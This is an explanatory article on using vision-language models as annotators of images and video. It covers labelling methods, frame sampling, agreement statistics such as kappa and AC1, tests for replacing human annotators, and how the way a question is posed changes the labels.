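# Vision-language models as annotators of images and video: agreement with people, errors and uses

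## Vision-language models as annotators

Annotating images and video means attaching labels to them that a program or a researcher can use. People use the labels to train classifiers, build benchmarks and find uploads that break a platform's rules. Social scientists also use them to count things in footage they don't have time to watch. People long did the labeling by hand, but since about 2023 a growing share has gone to vision-language models, which take images or video together with text. The user sends the model a prompt with the image or video and stores the reply as the label.

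An annotator might be given a thousand street photographs and asked to record which of ten objects appear in each: person, car, bus, truck, bicycle, motorbike, traffic light, stop sign, backpack, handbag. This list is the label set, and an answer outside it is no use to whoever ordered the tags, even if it is true. In *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Good Annotators for Image Tagging?*, Xie, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked a model what objects a street scene contained without giving it a list, and the reply included "van" and "banner". Judging an annotator also requires reference labels, which are answers for the same photographs to score against. People usually made these labels, which can be wrong.

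Tagging the folder is a multi-label job because one photograph can show a bus, a cyclist and a traffic light. COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs with 80 categories, averages 2.9 labels per image. A single-label job allows exactly one category per image. The best-known example is ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. Single labels suit street scenes badly because the annotator has to choose between the bus and the cyclist.

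Ordinal labels are positions on an ordered scale, such as a rating from 1 to 5 of how crowded the pavement is. Labelling a 5 as a 4 is a smaller mistake than labelling it as a 1. Emotion ratings often use an ordinal or continuous scale. Time-segment labels mark when something starts and ends in a video, such as a cyclist crossing the road from 0:12 to 0:15.

### How a model turns a picture into a label

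A matching model scores how well an image fits each of a list of texts. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, and Google's later SigLIP are the usual examples. Their makers train two networks side by side on huge numbers of images with captions. One network converts images into vectors (long lists of numbers), the other does the same for texts, and training pulls each picture's vector towards that of its own caption and away from the rest. Tagging a photograph then takes four steps:

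1. The image network converts the photograph into a vector.
2. The text network converts a phrase for each category, such as "a photo of a bicycle", into a vector. Users often average several phrasings per category.
3. A program computes the similarity of the image vector to each text vector, normally the cosine of the angle between them.
4. For a single-label job the program takes the category with the highest score. For a multi-label job it keeps every category above some threshold, which a person has to choose.

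The result cannot fall outside the label set, because scoring the supplied texts is all the model does.

Generative models, such as GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen-VL, answer a prompt in free text. *GazeBehavior Annotation Toolkit (GBAT)* (2026), which labels videos of children with their caregivers, uses Tarsier 2, an open model with typical parts. A SigLIP image encoder turns each frame into vectors, and a small network converts those vectors into the form in which a language model receives words. The language model, Qwen2, then writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the frames, the prompt and the tokens already written. For the street photographs, the prompt might list the ten names and ask for those present, separated by commas. It might instead ask about one object at a time, which changes the labels.

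A program still has to match the model's text to entries in the label set, and this step causes more trouble than one would expect. The toolkit's developers sometimes got "close and facing away from adult" instead of the permitted "close but facing away from adult", even with the model's randomness set to its minimum. When the list is long, the model may name a category that isn't on it, which is called an out-of-list answer. Some evaluators count these answers as errors. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, put all 1,000 ImageNet names into the prompt, converted each out-of-list answer into a text vector and replaced it with the nearest permitted name. A third approach is to restrict the model's output in advance so that it can produce only permitted labels.

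Generative models also take far more computing power to run. Xie and colleagues found that, on COCO, asking a mid-sized Qwen model about each category separately took more than 160 times as much GPU time as running CLIP. But a generative model lets the user write definitions and exceptions into the prompt and ask for more than a label. In *Large Vision Language Models as Algorithmic Reasoners for Multimodal Annotations*, Raza and Raza had models return a written rationale and a confidence score with every label.

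### What "off-the-shelf" leaves out

A model is off-the-shelf when its user only prompts it and does no training on the labelling task at hand. In *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) at TikTok trained one labeller on one to five million human-labelled videos per type of violation. They gave another, a generative model, further pretraining on short videos before prompting it. Neither of these counts as off-the-shelf. For comparison, they also ran GPT-5 with the platform's guidelines in the prompt, and it does count because they used it unmodified.

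The same criterion excludes a matching model whose category vectors were tuned on labelled examples. It allows a long prompt, or even a few worked examples in the prompt, because neither changes the model. The term also covers models that may have seen the images before. ImageNet and COCO have been on the web for more than a decade, and a model's original training may well have included them.

### How a video becomes a set of frames

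A one-minute clip at 30 frames per second holds 1,800 frames, most of them nearly identical to their neighbours. Sending them all to a model would be slow and expensive, so researchers usually send a sample. Zhu and Gligorić (2026), in *Paying for Too Many Tokens?*, compared uniform sampling, which takes frames at fixed intervals, with shot-change sampling, which takes frames around likely cuts. To find the cuts, shot-change sampling scores each pair of consecutive frames by the average pixel-by-pixel difference in brightness plus a measure of how far the overall distribution of brightness has shifted, and looks for peaks in the score. Zhu and Gligorić arranged the 9 or 16 chosen frames in a grid as a single image, with a prompt explaining that the frames run in chronological order and listing the permitted labels.

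Commercial services can sample frames themselves. Google's developer documentation, *Video understanding*, says that Gemini takes one frame per second by default and that fast action may lose detail at that rate. Users can change the rate, and some newer Gemini models can also work without a fixed one. *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (Doshi and Lučić, 2026), published in September, announced a mode in which the model requests particular stretches of frames, audio or transcript as it works on the question.

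Frames are only one way to present a video to a model. Pipal, Vogel and Wack (2026), in *What Does the Model See?*, list others, including a transcript of the speech, the on-screen text, the original file with its sound, and a description already written by a model. They express the process as Ŷ = f(R(X)), where X is the original video, R is the procedure that prepares it, f is the model, and Ŷ is the resulting label. Two researchers with the same videos, model and instructions can get different data because they chose a different R. For instance, sixteen frames spread over a minute are about four seconds apart, so they can miss a caption that stays up for two seconds.

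### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose 100 of the street photographs have reference labels, and 20 of those contain a bicycle. A model tags 25 of the 100 as "bicycle" and is right about 15 of them. That makes 15 true positives, 10 false positives (tagged photographs without a bicycle) and 5 false negatives (photographs of a bicycle that the model didn't tag).

Precision is the share of the model's tags that are correct, 15 out of 25, or 0.60. Recall is the share of real bicycles that the model found, 15 out of 20, or 0.75. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low:

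F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives) = 30 / 45 ≈ 0.67.

Plain accuracy, the share of all photographs on which the model is right, is 85% here, but a program that never used the tag "bicycle" would score 80%. Chance-corrected measures of agreement, such as Cohen's kappa, account for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance.

Ten categories give ten sets of counts, and the result depends on how one combines them. Pooling the counts lets common objects such as "person" dominate. Averaging over categories gives "stop sign" the same weight as "person", so a model that is weak on rare objects looks worse. For models that give each image a score, researchers use mean average precision. For each category, they rank the images by score and average the precision at the position of every image that belongs to the category. They then average the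 results over categories.

### From crowd workers to current models

Labelling large datasets by hand took a lot of organisation. For COCO, released in 2014, eight workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, labelled each image independently. They first marked broad groups such as "animal" and then dragged icons for particular categories onto the objects. The researchers kept a category if any of the eight had marked it, and left false positives to be removed at a later stage. *Towards Cost-Efficient Video Dataset Construction with Large Language Models* (Mohammed, Adams and colleagues, 2026) describes similar manual work for video. For UCF101, an early collection of human actions, researchers downloaded candidate clips and removed the irrelevant ones by hand. For the larger Kinetics, researchers matched a list of actions against YouTube titles and paid crowd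 workers to annotate the clips.

Before CLIP was released in 2021, adding a category such as "e-scooter" meant collecting labelled pictures of e-scooters and training a classifier on them. Models like CLIP, which match images to text, let users add a category by typing its name. Generative models that accept images became widely available in 2023, with OpenAI's GPT-4V and the open model LLaVA. That same year, researchers reported that ChatGPT outperformed crowd workers on several political text-labelling tasks, and others soon applied the method to images.

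Models in use by autumn 2026 include GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.3, Qwen3-VL and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Published measurements lag behind model releases. Zhu and Gligorić's October 2026 study tested several recent models, but its main results come from GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

### What the labels cost

Price drives much of the adoption. In *ACT as Human*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025) estimated the cost of annotating 50,000 small images in ten categories. People would cost $4,000, at $0.08 an image, and GPT-4o about $100, though the GPT-4o figure allows only about 200 tokens per image. *A Visual Information Extraction System Using Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) gives a more recent estimate for 10,000 scanned forms from cognitive tests, of $1,480 for people at $20.05 an hour and $122 for GPT-5.4-mini.

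Both works also give the total cost when people check part of the output, which reduces the saving. With these checks, the images cost $600, about a seventh of the all-human price, and the forms cost $722, about half.

Some estimates of the savings are much larger. Xie and colleagues put the cost of model labels as low as a thousandth of the human cost, but don't show the calculation. *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (Griffin, Gangwar and colleagues, 2025) compares $1.18 for a model with $124,092 for people to draw about 3.4 million boxes around objects. The $1.18 is the price of renting one GPU for just over an hour. The model was a small specialised detector, which is much cheaper to run than a large generative model. Most of the paper's authors work for Voxel51, which sells software for managing image datasets.

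Video costs more than images for both people and models to label. According to *Video Understanding* (2026), human labelling of the 10,000 videos in QVHighlights cost about $16,000 and took three months. Zhu and Gligorić paid about $0.34 to label a one-minute video with GPT-4o-mini at one frame per second, and $0.007 with sixteen frames in a single grid. At those rates, 10,000 videos would cost about $3,400 or $70, though the labels were simpler than those in QVHighlights. The gap between human and model costs is narrower at TikTok, where Chen and colleagues set the human cost of a video at 1 unit and put commercial models at 0.34 to 0.51 and a model on the company's own machines at 0.068.

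### The case for replacing human annotators

A low price is a reason to use a model only if the labels are good enough. Xie and colleagues add that quality can suffer when people label thousands of images because, unlike models, they tire and lose attention. The full case for replacing human annotators with a model depends on five premises.

1. Models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. Two careful annotators will not tag a thousand photographs identically, so it would be unfair to hold a model to perfection. Mohammed and colleagues turned this premise into a test. They took a panel of four annotators, replaced one of them with a model, and measured whether agreement within the panel fell. Their models had only the titles and descriptions of videos to go on, but the same test works for labels made from the pictures themselves.

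2. The label does not hang on incidental wording. "Is there a bicycle in this image?" and "Decide whether this image contains a bicycle" ask for the same thing and ought to produce the same tags. So should the same list of objects in a different order.

3. The human labels used for comparison are right. Precision and recall count every departure from the reference label as the model's mistake. Lin and colleagues make the assumption openly, taking the human label as the truth for most if not all items.

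4. The remaining errors are scattered, not patterned. If a model misses one bicycle in ten at random, running it three times and taking the majority recovers most of them. If it misses every bicycle that is half hidden behind a parked car, it will miss them on all three runs. An error of that sort, which recurs for a type of item and survives repetition, is a systematic error.

5. The intended use tolerates them. Someone who wants a few bicycle pictures for a brochure loses nothing when the model overlooks some. A researcher who compares cycling in two cities needs the errors to be alike in both. On a video platform, a wrong label can cost an uploader the audience for a clip that broke no rule.

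## Agreement, accuracy and reliability

A model can agree with people and still be wrong, because the people may be wrong too. Accuracy is how well labels match the truth. Agreement is how well the labels of two annotators match, whether they are people or models. Reliability is how consistently an annotator labels the same thing when it labels it again. If a photograph shows a moped, and a person and a model both tag it "bicycle", and the model repeats that tag on all ten runs, then agreement and reliability are perfect for that photograph but accuracy is zero.

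Most studies can measure only agreement, and the "accuracy" in a results table is usually agreement with the reference labels.

A model can answer consistently and still be wrong, so checking consistency without known answers can miss inaccurate models. In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026) tested four commercial chat models on eye charts, where the correct answers aren't in dispute. Each chart had 61 letter Es, each turned in one of four directions. On four of the charts every E pointed the same way, so a reliable model should give the same answer for all 61. Gemini in its fast mode did so in 96% of trials, but only 43% of its answers across the E charts were right. Claude did so in every trial but got every E on the upward-pointing chart wrong, mostly reading them as pointing down. GPT was just as consistent and 97%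 accurate.

This is a weak kind of consistency, because the model gives all 61 answers in a single reply, and after writing "right" twenty times it will probably write it again. Repeating the whole request is a stricter check, but a model set to low randomness can still repeat a wrong answer.

Wasif and colleagues also tried to estimate accuracy without the answer key by measuring how often each model matched the most common answer across all models, modes and operators. This estimate had a correlation of 0.998 with true accuracy over eight combinations of model and mode, probably because the models made different mistakes, so a wrong answer was rarely the most common one. If all the models had read "up" as "down", the method would have counted that mistake as correct.

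### Four measures of agreement

Percent agreement, written p_a, is the share of items that two annotators label alike. It is easy to understand but overstates agreement, because two people who choose "yes" or "no" by tossing coins will agree half the time. Kilem Gwet's textbook chapter *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings* (AgreeStat) describes these chance matches as a bonus that inflates the figure. Researchers can't identify the matches individually, so they usually estimate their share, p_e, and subtract it.

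Cohen's kappa, from 1960, is the most widely used result:

κ = (p_a − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Cohen estimated p_e from how often each annotator uses each label. If one annotator says "yes" to a share p₁ of the items and the other to a share p₂, then p_e = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Kappa is 1 when the annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

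α = 1 − D_o / D_e

For unordered categories, D_o is the share of pairs of labels on the same item that differ. D_e is the share that would differ if pairs were drawn at random from all the labels pooled together. Alpha works with any number of annotators, even if some skipped items. On an ordinal scale, it can also take account of distance, so that a 5 and a 4 count as a smaller disagreement than a 5 and a 1.

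Gwet's own coefficient, AC1, has the same form as kappa but a different p_e. With K categories, and π_k for the average share of labels that fall in category k,

p_e = (1 / (K − 1)) × Σ π_k(1 − π_k)

For a yes/no label this comes to 2π(1 − π), which never exceeds 0.5.

If people mark 100 of 1,000 photographs as containing a stop sign, and a model marks 60 of those and 40 others, they agree on 60 "yes" and 860 "no" answers, or 92% of the photographs. Both say "yes" to a tenth of the photographs, so Cohen's chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.56. Gwet's chance agreement is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and AC1 is (0.92 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.90. An annotator who said "no" to every photograph without looking would agree with people on 90% of them, with a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.89.

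| Annotator | Percent agreement | Cohen's kappa | Krippendorff's alpha | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 92% | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| Always "no" | 90% | 0 | −0.05 | 0.89 |

Kappa and alpha clearly separate a model that finds 60 stop signs from an annotator who finds none, but percent agreement and AC1 barely do.

### The kappa paradox

A drawback of kappa is that it depends on the balance of the labels as well as the number of mistakes. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 photographs had contained a stop sign, and the model had again missed 40 and added 40. Agreement would still be 92%, but kappa would be 0.84 instead of 0.56. Statisticians use the term "kappa paradox" for cases where annotators agree on nearly everything but kappa is low because one label dominates.

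*High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) includes a real example in which three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials. One question was whether a trial had randomised individuals or whole communities. All three evaluators gave the same answer for 84% of the trials, but kappa was 0.04, while AC1 was 0.88. (AC1 can be higher than 84% because that figure counts only the trials on which all three agreed. Average agreement between pairs of evaluators was about 89%.) Zec and colleagues conclude that researchers might do best to always use AC1.

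One evaluator never answered "community". The other two gave that answer four and six times, and the share of unanimous trials implies that they both gave it on exactly one trial. The evaluators therefore hardly agreed about which trials were the unusual ones, and a kappa near zero is a fair summary of that. The estimate is very uncertain, however, with a confidence interval from −1 to 1.

Gwet's objection to kappa is more basic. Cohen's p_e is a probability of agreement only if the two annotators label independently, and annotators looking at the same picture do not. This is a good reason not to read kappa literally as "agreement with the luck removed", but it doesn't make AC1 suitable for annotation work, where the rare label is often the one that matters most, such as a stop sign or a video that breaks a rule. For such tasks it is sensible to publish the four counts, or precision and recall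 on the rare label, next to any coefficient. The model above has a precision and a recall of 0.60, which are more useful to a buyer than its kappa of 0.56 or its AC1 of 0.90.

Verbal grades for these numbers also need care. On a popular scale, reproduced in *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, a kappa above 0.40 is "moderate", above 0.60 "substantial" and above 0.80 "almost perfect". Landis and Koch, who proposed the scale, admitted that the cut-offs were arbitrary. If it were applied to AC1, the annotator who always says "no" would be rated "almost perfect". The review *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against using the scale for AC1 because values of the two coefficients are not comparable.

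### Comparison with a rule that ignores the video

Something like the always-"no" annotator occurs in real evaluations. In *CodingVBench* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), three people watched 360 short videos and marked whether each showed what a text prompt had requested, such as a baby waking up. Coding models had made two thirds of the videos by writing animation programs, and a video generator, MiniMax-H3, had made the rest. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were then asked to make the same judgment from eight frames of each video.

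Sol matched 92.7% of the human labels and Sonnet 93.9%. Accepting every video would match 88.6%. VBench, an established set of automatic metrics, matched only 71.6%, although the researchers had picked half of the prompts because VBench passed one version of the video and failed another.

The models compare less well with accepting every video on the animations, because people had passed 230 of the 239. Accepting everything scores 96.2% there, compared with 95.4% for Sol and 96.7% for Sonnet, which is ahead by one video. Sonnet's kappa, calculated from the published counts, is about 0.19 on the animations and 0.60 overall. Both models gained their advantage over accepting everything on the generated footage, but even there Sol passed 37.5% of the videos that people had failed, and Sonnet passed 43.8%. These two error rates are the most important figures for a user who wants to filter out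 failures.

The human labels show the paradox too. Pairs of annotators agreed on 92 to 96% of the animations, but their kappa was only 0.34 to 0.42. On the generated footage, where failures were common, their kappa was 0.72.

Zhu and colleagues also ran a check that comes closer to measuring accuracy. They took correct animations and introduced one error into each, for example by redirecting an arrow so that it missed the target or freezing the actor. Because they made and inspected the changes themselves, they knew which version was right. Sol scored all 50 flawed versions below their originals. It accepted both versions in nine of ten further pairs that differed only in colour. Ranking two versions is easier than rejecting a bad one seen on its own, so these results don't invalidate the 37.5% figure.

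### The human ceiling

How high an agreement coefficient must be to count as good enough depends on the task, because people agree with one another more on some tasks than on others. Researchers therefore compare a model's agreement with people to people's agreement with one another, known as the human ceiling.

*When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (Huang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies image generators that draw things a prompt mentions but doesn't request. Given "The coach is as fierce as a tiger", for example, a generator may put a tiger on the team's banner. Human annotators sorted the images into four categories: the unrequested object spoils the picture, appears harmlessly, appears in a fitting way, or is absent. Claude Opus 5 then labelled the images, with questions that the researchers had revised using some of the human labels.

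| Cohen's kappa | Claude Opus 5 with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Does the thing appear? | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Is its treatment right or wrong? | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Which of the four categories? | 0.58 | 0.70 |

The model's agreement with people had a kappa of 0.58, which is well below a perfect 1 but closer to the 0.70 between people. Huang and colleagues say that the model agrees with people "nearly as well" as people agree with each other, and consider its labels good enough for estimating overall rates but not for interpreting each image in detail.

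Agreement varied widely around the overall figure, depending on the type of prompt. For prompts about what somebody believes or imagines, the four-category kappas were 0.42 for the model and 0.47 for people, so the task is hard for both. For prompts where an object should be hidden from view, people reached 0.75 and the model 0.41, a gap that comes from the model rather than the difficulty of the task. For prompts with a plain negation, the model reached 1.00 and people 0.83, which would put the model above the ceiling set by agreement between people.

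The two columns cover different images, however. The model's score comes from 1,118 images on which the two annotators' labels had overlapped, while the human score comes from 2,688 images, including many on which the annotators had disagreed. Dropping the disputed images makes the model's test easier, so the true gap is probably wider than the one between 0.58 and 0.70, and the perfect score on negation isn't evidence that the model beats people.

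A model can nevertheless legitimately agree with people more than they agree with each other. Suppose two people each answer 90% of yes/no questions correctly and make their errors independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.81 + 0.01, or 82% of the time. A model that is always right agrees with each of them 90% of the time. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) demonstrated the effect in simulation. Its two noisy annotators reached a kappa of 0.16 with each other, and a simple model trained on their labels reached about 0.35 with them. The advantage disappeared when the model lacked too much of the information that the annotators were using. Human agreement therefore doesn't limit how well a model can do, although it is a useful comparison and does predict how well models do. *Benchmarks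 for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (2026) found that models matched people better on the aspects of street scenes on which people agreed more.

A model can agree with people about as often as they agree with each other and still change a study's findings. *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of the inner workings of image generators, had people label generated images and then repeated the labelling with a Qwen model. In four of five experiments, the model agreed with an individual annotator about as often as two annotators agreed with each other. Yet one effect shrank from 7.9 percentage points with the human labels to 2.5 with the model's, and was no longer statistically significant.

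### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

Comparing two kappas by eye does not establish how large a gap is acceptable or whether the gap could be due to chance. Several groups have developed formal tests for this comparison.

Mohammed and colleagues ran two panel tests in which the task was to decide, from titles and descriptions rather than footage, which of 1,047 YouTube videos to keep for a dataset on emotions. In the first, called leave one rater out, a model replaces each of the four human annotators in turn. They scored this test by the panel's average AC1. In the second, add one rater in, the model joins all four people as a fifth member.

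The four-person panel had an AC1 agreement score of 0.59. Replacing one person with a model lowered the score in all 16 cases, by between 0.04 (Qwen3.6 for a non-expert) and 0.33 (Claude Sonnet 4.6 for an expert). Adding Qwen3.6 as a fifth member lowered it to 0.54, and adding GPT-5.2 lowered it to 0.38. None of these drops appears to be due to chance.

The instructions, which told annotators to keep a video whenever in doubt, may explain part of this. The models applied this rule literally. The published precision and recall imply that the models' own decisions kept between 42% and 69% of the videos, while at least three of the four people wanted to keep only 15%. The two non-experts worked from the same written instructions, so people evidently read them more strictly than the models did.

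The researchers chose AC1 to avoid the kappa paradox, but it has the weakness described above. A program that discarded every video would match the majority label 85% of the time, for an AC1 of 0.83. The paper also misprints the formula's denominator as 1 − p_a instead of 1 − p_e. On the stop-sign example, the printed formula would give 9.25, although AC1 cannot exceed 1.

Leave one rater out has a subtler problem in this form. A model fails only if the drop in agreement is statistically significant, so a small sample, in which few things are significant, makes it easier to pass. The alternative annotator test, which Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) introduced in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, puts the burden of proof on the model. It needs at least three annotators and some 50 to 100 items:

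1. Set one annotator aside.
2. On each item, count how many of the remaining annotators the model matches, and how many the absent annotator matches.
3. Work out the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, ρ_f, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model, ρ_h. Ties count towards both.
4. Test whether ρ_f is significantly greater than ρ_h − ε. The allowance ε reflects the lower cost of the model, and is 0.1 against crowd workers, 0.15 against skilled annotators and 0.2 against experts.
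5. Do the same for every annotator, correcting for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Two of the ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues used contain images. In one, six skilled annotators had scored features of skin lesions. Gemini 1.5 Pro won against all six and GPT-4o against none, even though their correlations with the human scores were close, at 0.73 and 0.67 respectively. The models did well on colour but poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders. Both models date from 2024, so the example is more useful as an illustration of the method than as evidence about current models.

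The test measures only closeness to the panel. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for category labels, the best possible model under this test always predicts the annotators' majority vote. Such a model repeats any mistake that most of the panel shares.

Step 2 also requires the same people to label every item, which crowd workers rarely do. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) removed this condition in *AltRA-Test*. For each item, they draw three human labels at random, replace one with the model's, and compare Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human and mixed panels. They repeat this 300 times on resampled items. The model passes if, in about 95% of the repetitions, alpha falls by less than a tenth of the human disagreement (1 − α for the all-human panel). The allowed drop is therefore smaller when people agree more closely. On Flickr8k, a set of photographs with captions, human alpha was 0.87,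 which allows a drop of 0.013. The best mixed panel reached 0.85, and no model passed with the default prompt.

The same rule, scaled for four members and applied to the panel of Mohammed and colleagues, would allow a drop of about 0.03. Even Qwen, the least disruptive model, would fail this more lenient standard, with an average drop of 0.066.

Across 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, Omar and colleagues found that models passed the test in 95 of 201 pairings when each used its best prompt. Results on images depended heavily on the model. On CIFAR-10H, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, agreement among people had an alpha of 0.88. Swapping in Gemini 3.7 Flash raised it to 0.90, while swapping in GPT-5.6 Luna lowered it to 0.65. The researchers advise using the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, because a model that answers at random can start to pass when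 agreement falls below 0.1. Human agreement was below 0.2 on three of their six image and video datasets.

The CIFAR-10H photographs also come with the original dataset's labels, so passing the test can be compared with accuracy. The average annotator matched 94% of these labels. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that did at least as well, eight passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is encouraging, but annotators seldom make the same mistake on the dataset's ten categories, such as "ship" and "frog", so agreement was likely to track accuracy.

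## How the form of the question changes the label

Before a generative model can tag the street photographs, somebody has to decide how to ask. Researchers use four forms of question:

1. An open question, such as "What objects are in this image?" The model answers in its own words, and a program matches the answer to the label set.
2. A full list. The prompt names every category, and the model picks those that apply, or the single best one.
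3. Short multiple choice. The prompt offers a few options, usually four, and one of them is normally the reference label.
4. One yes/no question per class. The model answers "Is there a bicycle in this image?", then the same question about buses, and so on through the label set.

Switching from one form to another can alter the labels as much as switching to another model.

### Open questions and full lists

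Kisel and colleagues compared an open question with a full list of classes on 31,250 ImageNet images, with one class per answer. For the open question, they asked for a specific name for the main object, converted the reply into a text vector and took the class with the nearest vector. GPT-4o matched 70.9% of the original ImageNet labels with the open question and 76.4% with the list. InternVL3.5 also did better with the list, by 5 points, but Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-OneVision did better with the open question, by 2 and 9 points respectively.

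The score on an open question depends partly on the program that matches the model's replies to class names, a step that doesn't use the image. Kisel and colleagues tried three text encoders for this step, with and without averaging several phrasings of each class name. Scores for the same Qwen3-VL replies ranged from 57.7% to 68.7%.

In *Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets*, Ranario, Sridhar and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to name the disease, pest, species or ripeness in farm photographs, and had a language model grade the replies. A simpler string-matching program scored the same replies 4.7 to 17.4 points higher, partly because it accepted wrong answers. For example, it accepted "early blight" for a plant with target spot, another disease of the same crop.

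The form of the question changed which task was hardest. When the models chose from a few options, judging ripeness and quality was the hardest task, with an average accuracy of 37%. With open questions it became the easiest, at 40%, because a one-sentence description of a tomato tends to include the word "ripe" anyway. Accuracy on species identification fell from 50% to 15% because the models had to produce the exact name.

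Models sometimes give answers outside the list even when the prompt includes every permitted label, so a full list doesn't fully remove the matching problem. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes in the prompt, Kisel and colleagues got out-of-list answers for 0.9% of images from InternVL3.5, 5.3% from GPT-4o, 10.5% from Qwen3-VL and 26.8% from LLaVA-OneVision. Roughly a fifth to a third of these answers were fragments of a permitted name, and most of the others were different names.

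Models give out-of-list answers more often when the list contains no good answer. On images that the team's own re-annotation found to show none of the 1,000 classes, the rate was 16.4% for GPT-4o and 42.5% for LLaVA-OneVision. An out-of-list answer is therefore a weak sign that the label set doesn't fit the image, and it is worth recording before a program replaces it.

Replacing each out-of-list answer with the nearest permitted name raised LLaVA-OneVision's score against the original labels from 43.4% to 52.7%, and GPT-4o's from 75.4% to 76.4%. The comparison with open questions above uses the scores after replacement. Kisel and colleagues count 31 to 44% of the replacements as correct, depending on the model, but this includes images that show none of the classes, for which they accept any answer. Without those images, the share calculated from their published counts is 21 to 40%. Most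 of the replacements are therefore wrong, and they look the same as any other label.

Another way to keep a model's answers within the list is to number the classes and ask for a number. On a sample of 625 images, this nearly eliminated out-of-list answers, but accuracy fell for all four models. It fell from 74.2% to 70.2% for GPT-4o, from 64.2% to 48.0% for Qwen3-VL, and from 42.6% to 7.7% for LLaVA-OneVision. A wrong number can still be on the list, so a user who checked only for out-of-list answers would have thought the change was an improvement.

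### Short multiple choice

Models score much higher on multiple choice than when they choose from a full list, and their scores depend on how the wrong options are chosen. On the same 625 images, Kisel and colleagues gave each model the original label and three other classes. They picked the three at random, by similarity of name, or from the classes that a strong ImageNet classifier tends to confuse with the right one.

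| Agreement with the original label | Three random options | Three similar names | Three confusable classes | All 999 other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.6% | 95.9% | 90.7% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-VL | 99.3% | 93.1% | 85.8% | 64.2% |
| InternVL3.5 | 99.6% | 92.7% | 83.7% | 63.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 99.3% | 88.6% | 79.9% | 42.6% |

With random options the four models are indistinguishable. With the full list, GPT-4o leads LLaVA-OneVision by 32 points.

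None of the multiple-choice figures predicts how well a model would label new images, because whoever writes the options must already know the answer. The options also bias the model towards the label being tested. For 36 of the 625 images, the re-annotators had replaced the original label with another class, but GPT-4o still chose the original label almost every time when the only alternatives were three random classes.

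An annotator has to notice when no option fits, but models are poor at this. Ranario and colleagues removed the right answer from 30% of their multiple-choice questions, so that "None of the above" was correct. When the remaining options were plausible, such as other diseases of the same crop, the models picked one of them in 32 to 60% of cases. Five of the eight models picked a wrong option more often than "None of the above". When the wrong options were implausible, such as diseases of other crops, most of the models answered "None of the above" more often, both when it was correct and when the right answer was listed.

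Irrelevant features of the options, such as their length, can also change the label. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) reports that models tend to choose longer options. On photographs of birds, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right 26.6% of the time when the correct option was the shorter one. Asking separately whether each option was right, and taking the one with the highest probability of "yes", raised accuracy to 69.1%. But when all the options were equally short, the same method lowered accuracy from 61.0% to 51.3%, probably because the model could no longer compare similar birds side by side.

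Open questions avoid these effects but lead to other errors. *V-FAT* (2026), a benchmark of how often models follow text or prior knowledge instead of the picture, reports this error in 31.9% of multiple-choice answers and 17.1% of open ones. But a third of the open answers had other errors, often because they strayed from the question.

### Several images in one request

Sending ten images in one request saves money, because the model reads the long list of classes once instead of ten times. Kisel and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL were about as accurate with five or ten images per request as with one. LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy fell from 42.6% with one image to 34.9% with five and 27.2% with ten. The drop was largest for images late in the batch. For images in fifth place in a batch of five, the model's accuracy was 27%, compared with 56% when it was given the same images alone,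 though this comparison rests on only 63 images.

The order of the images also affected the stronger models. When all ten images in a batch came from the same ImageNet class instead of a mix of classes, agreement with the original labels rose from 75.8% to 86.0% for GPT-4o and from 63.5% to 77.0% for Qwen3-VL. The models often gave every image in the batch the same label. The gains were smaller against corrected labels (3.8 and 7.4 points), so some of the apparent improvement came from matching original labels that were wrong.

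Anyone who labels a folder sorted by subject, place or time could get the same effect unintentionally. A model is more likely to label a photograph of a moped as a bicycle if it appears among nine photographs of bicycles. Shuffling the images first is an easy precaution.

### One list or many yes/no questions

When an image can have several labels, the practical options are to ask the model for a full list or to ask one yes/no question per class. Xie and colleagues tried both with Qwen3-VL-8B on COCO and on Objects365, a larger collection from which they kept 251 categories. In their street scene, the model named ten objects when asked for a list, including a bus that wasn't there, and identified six when asked the yes/no questions.

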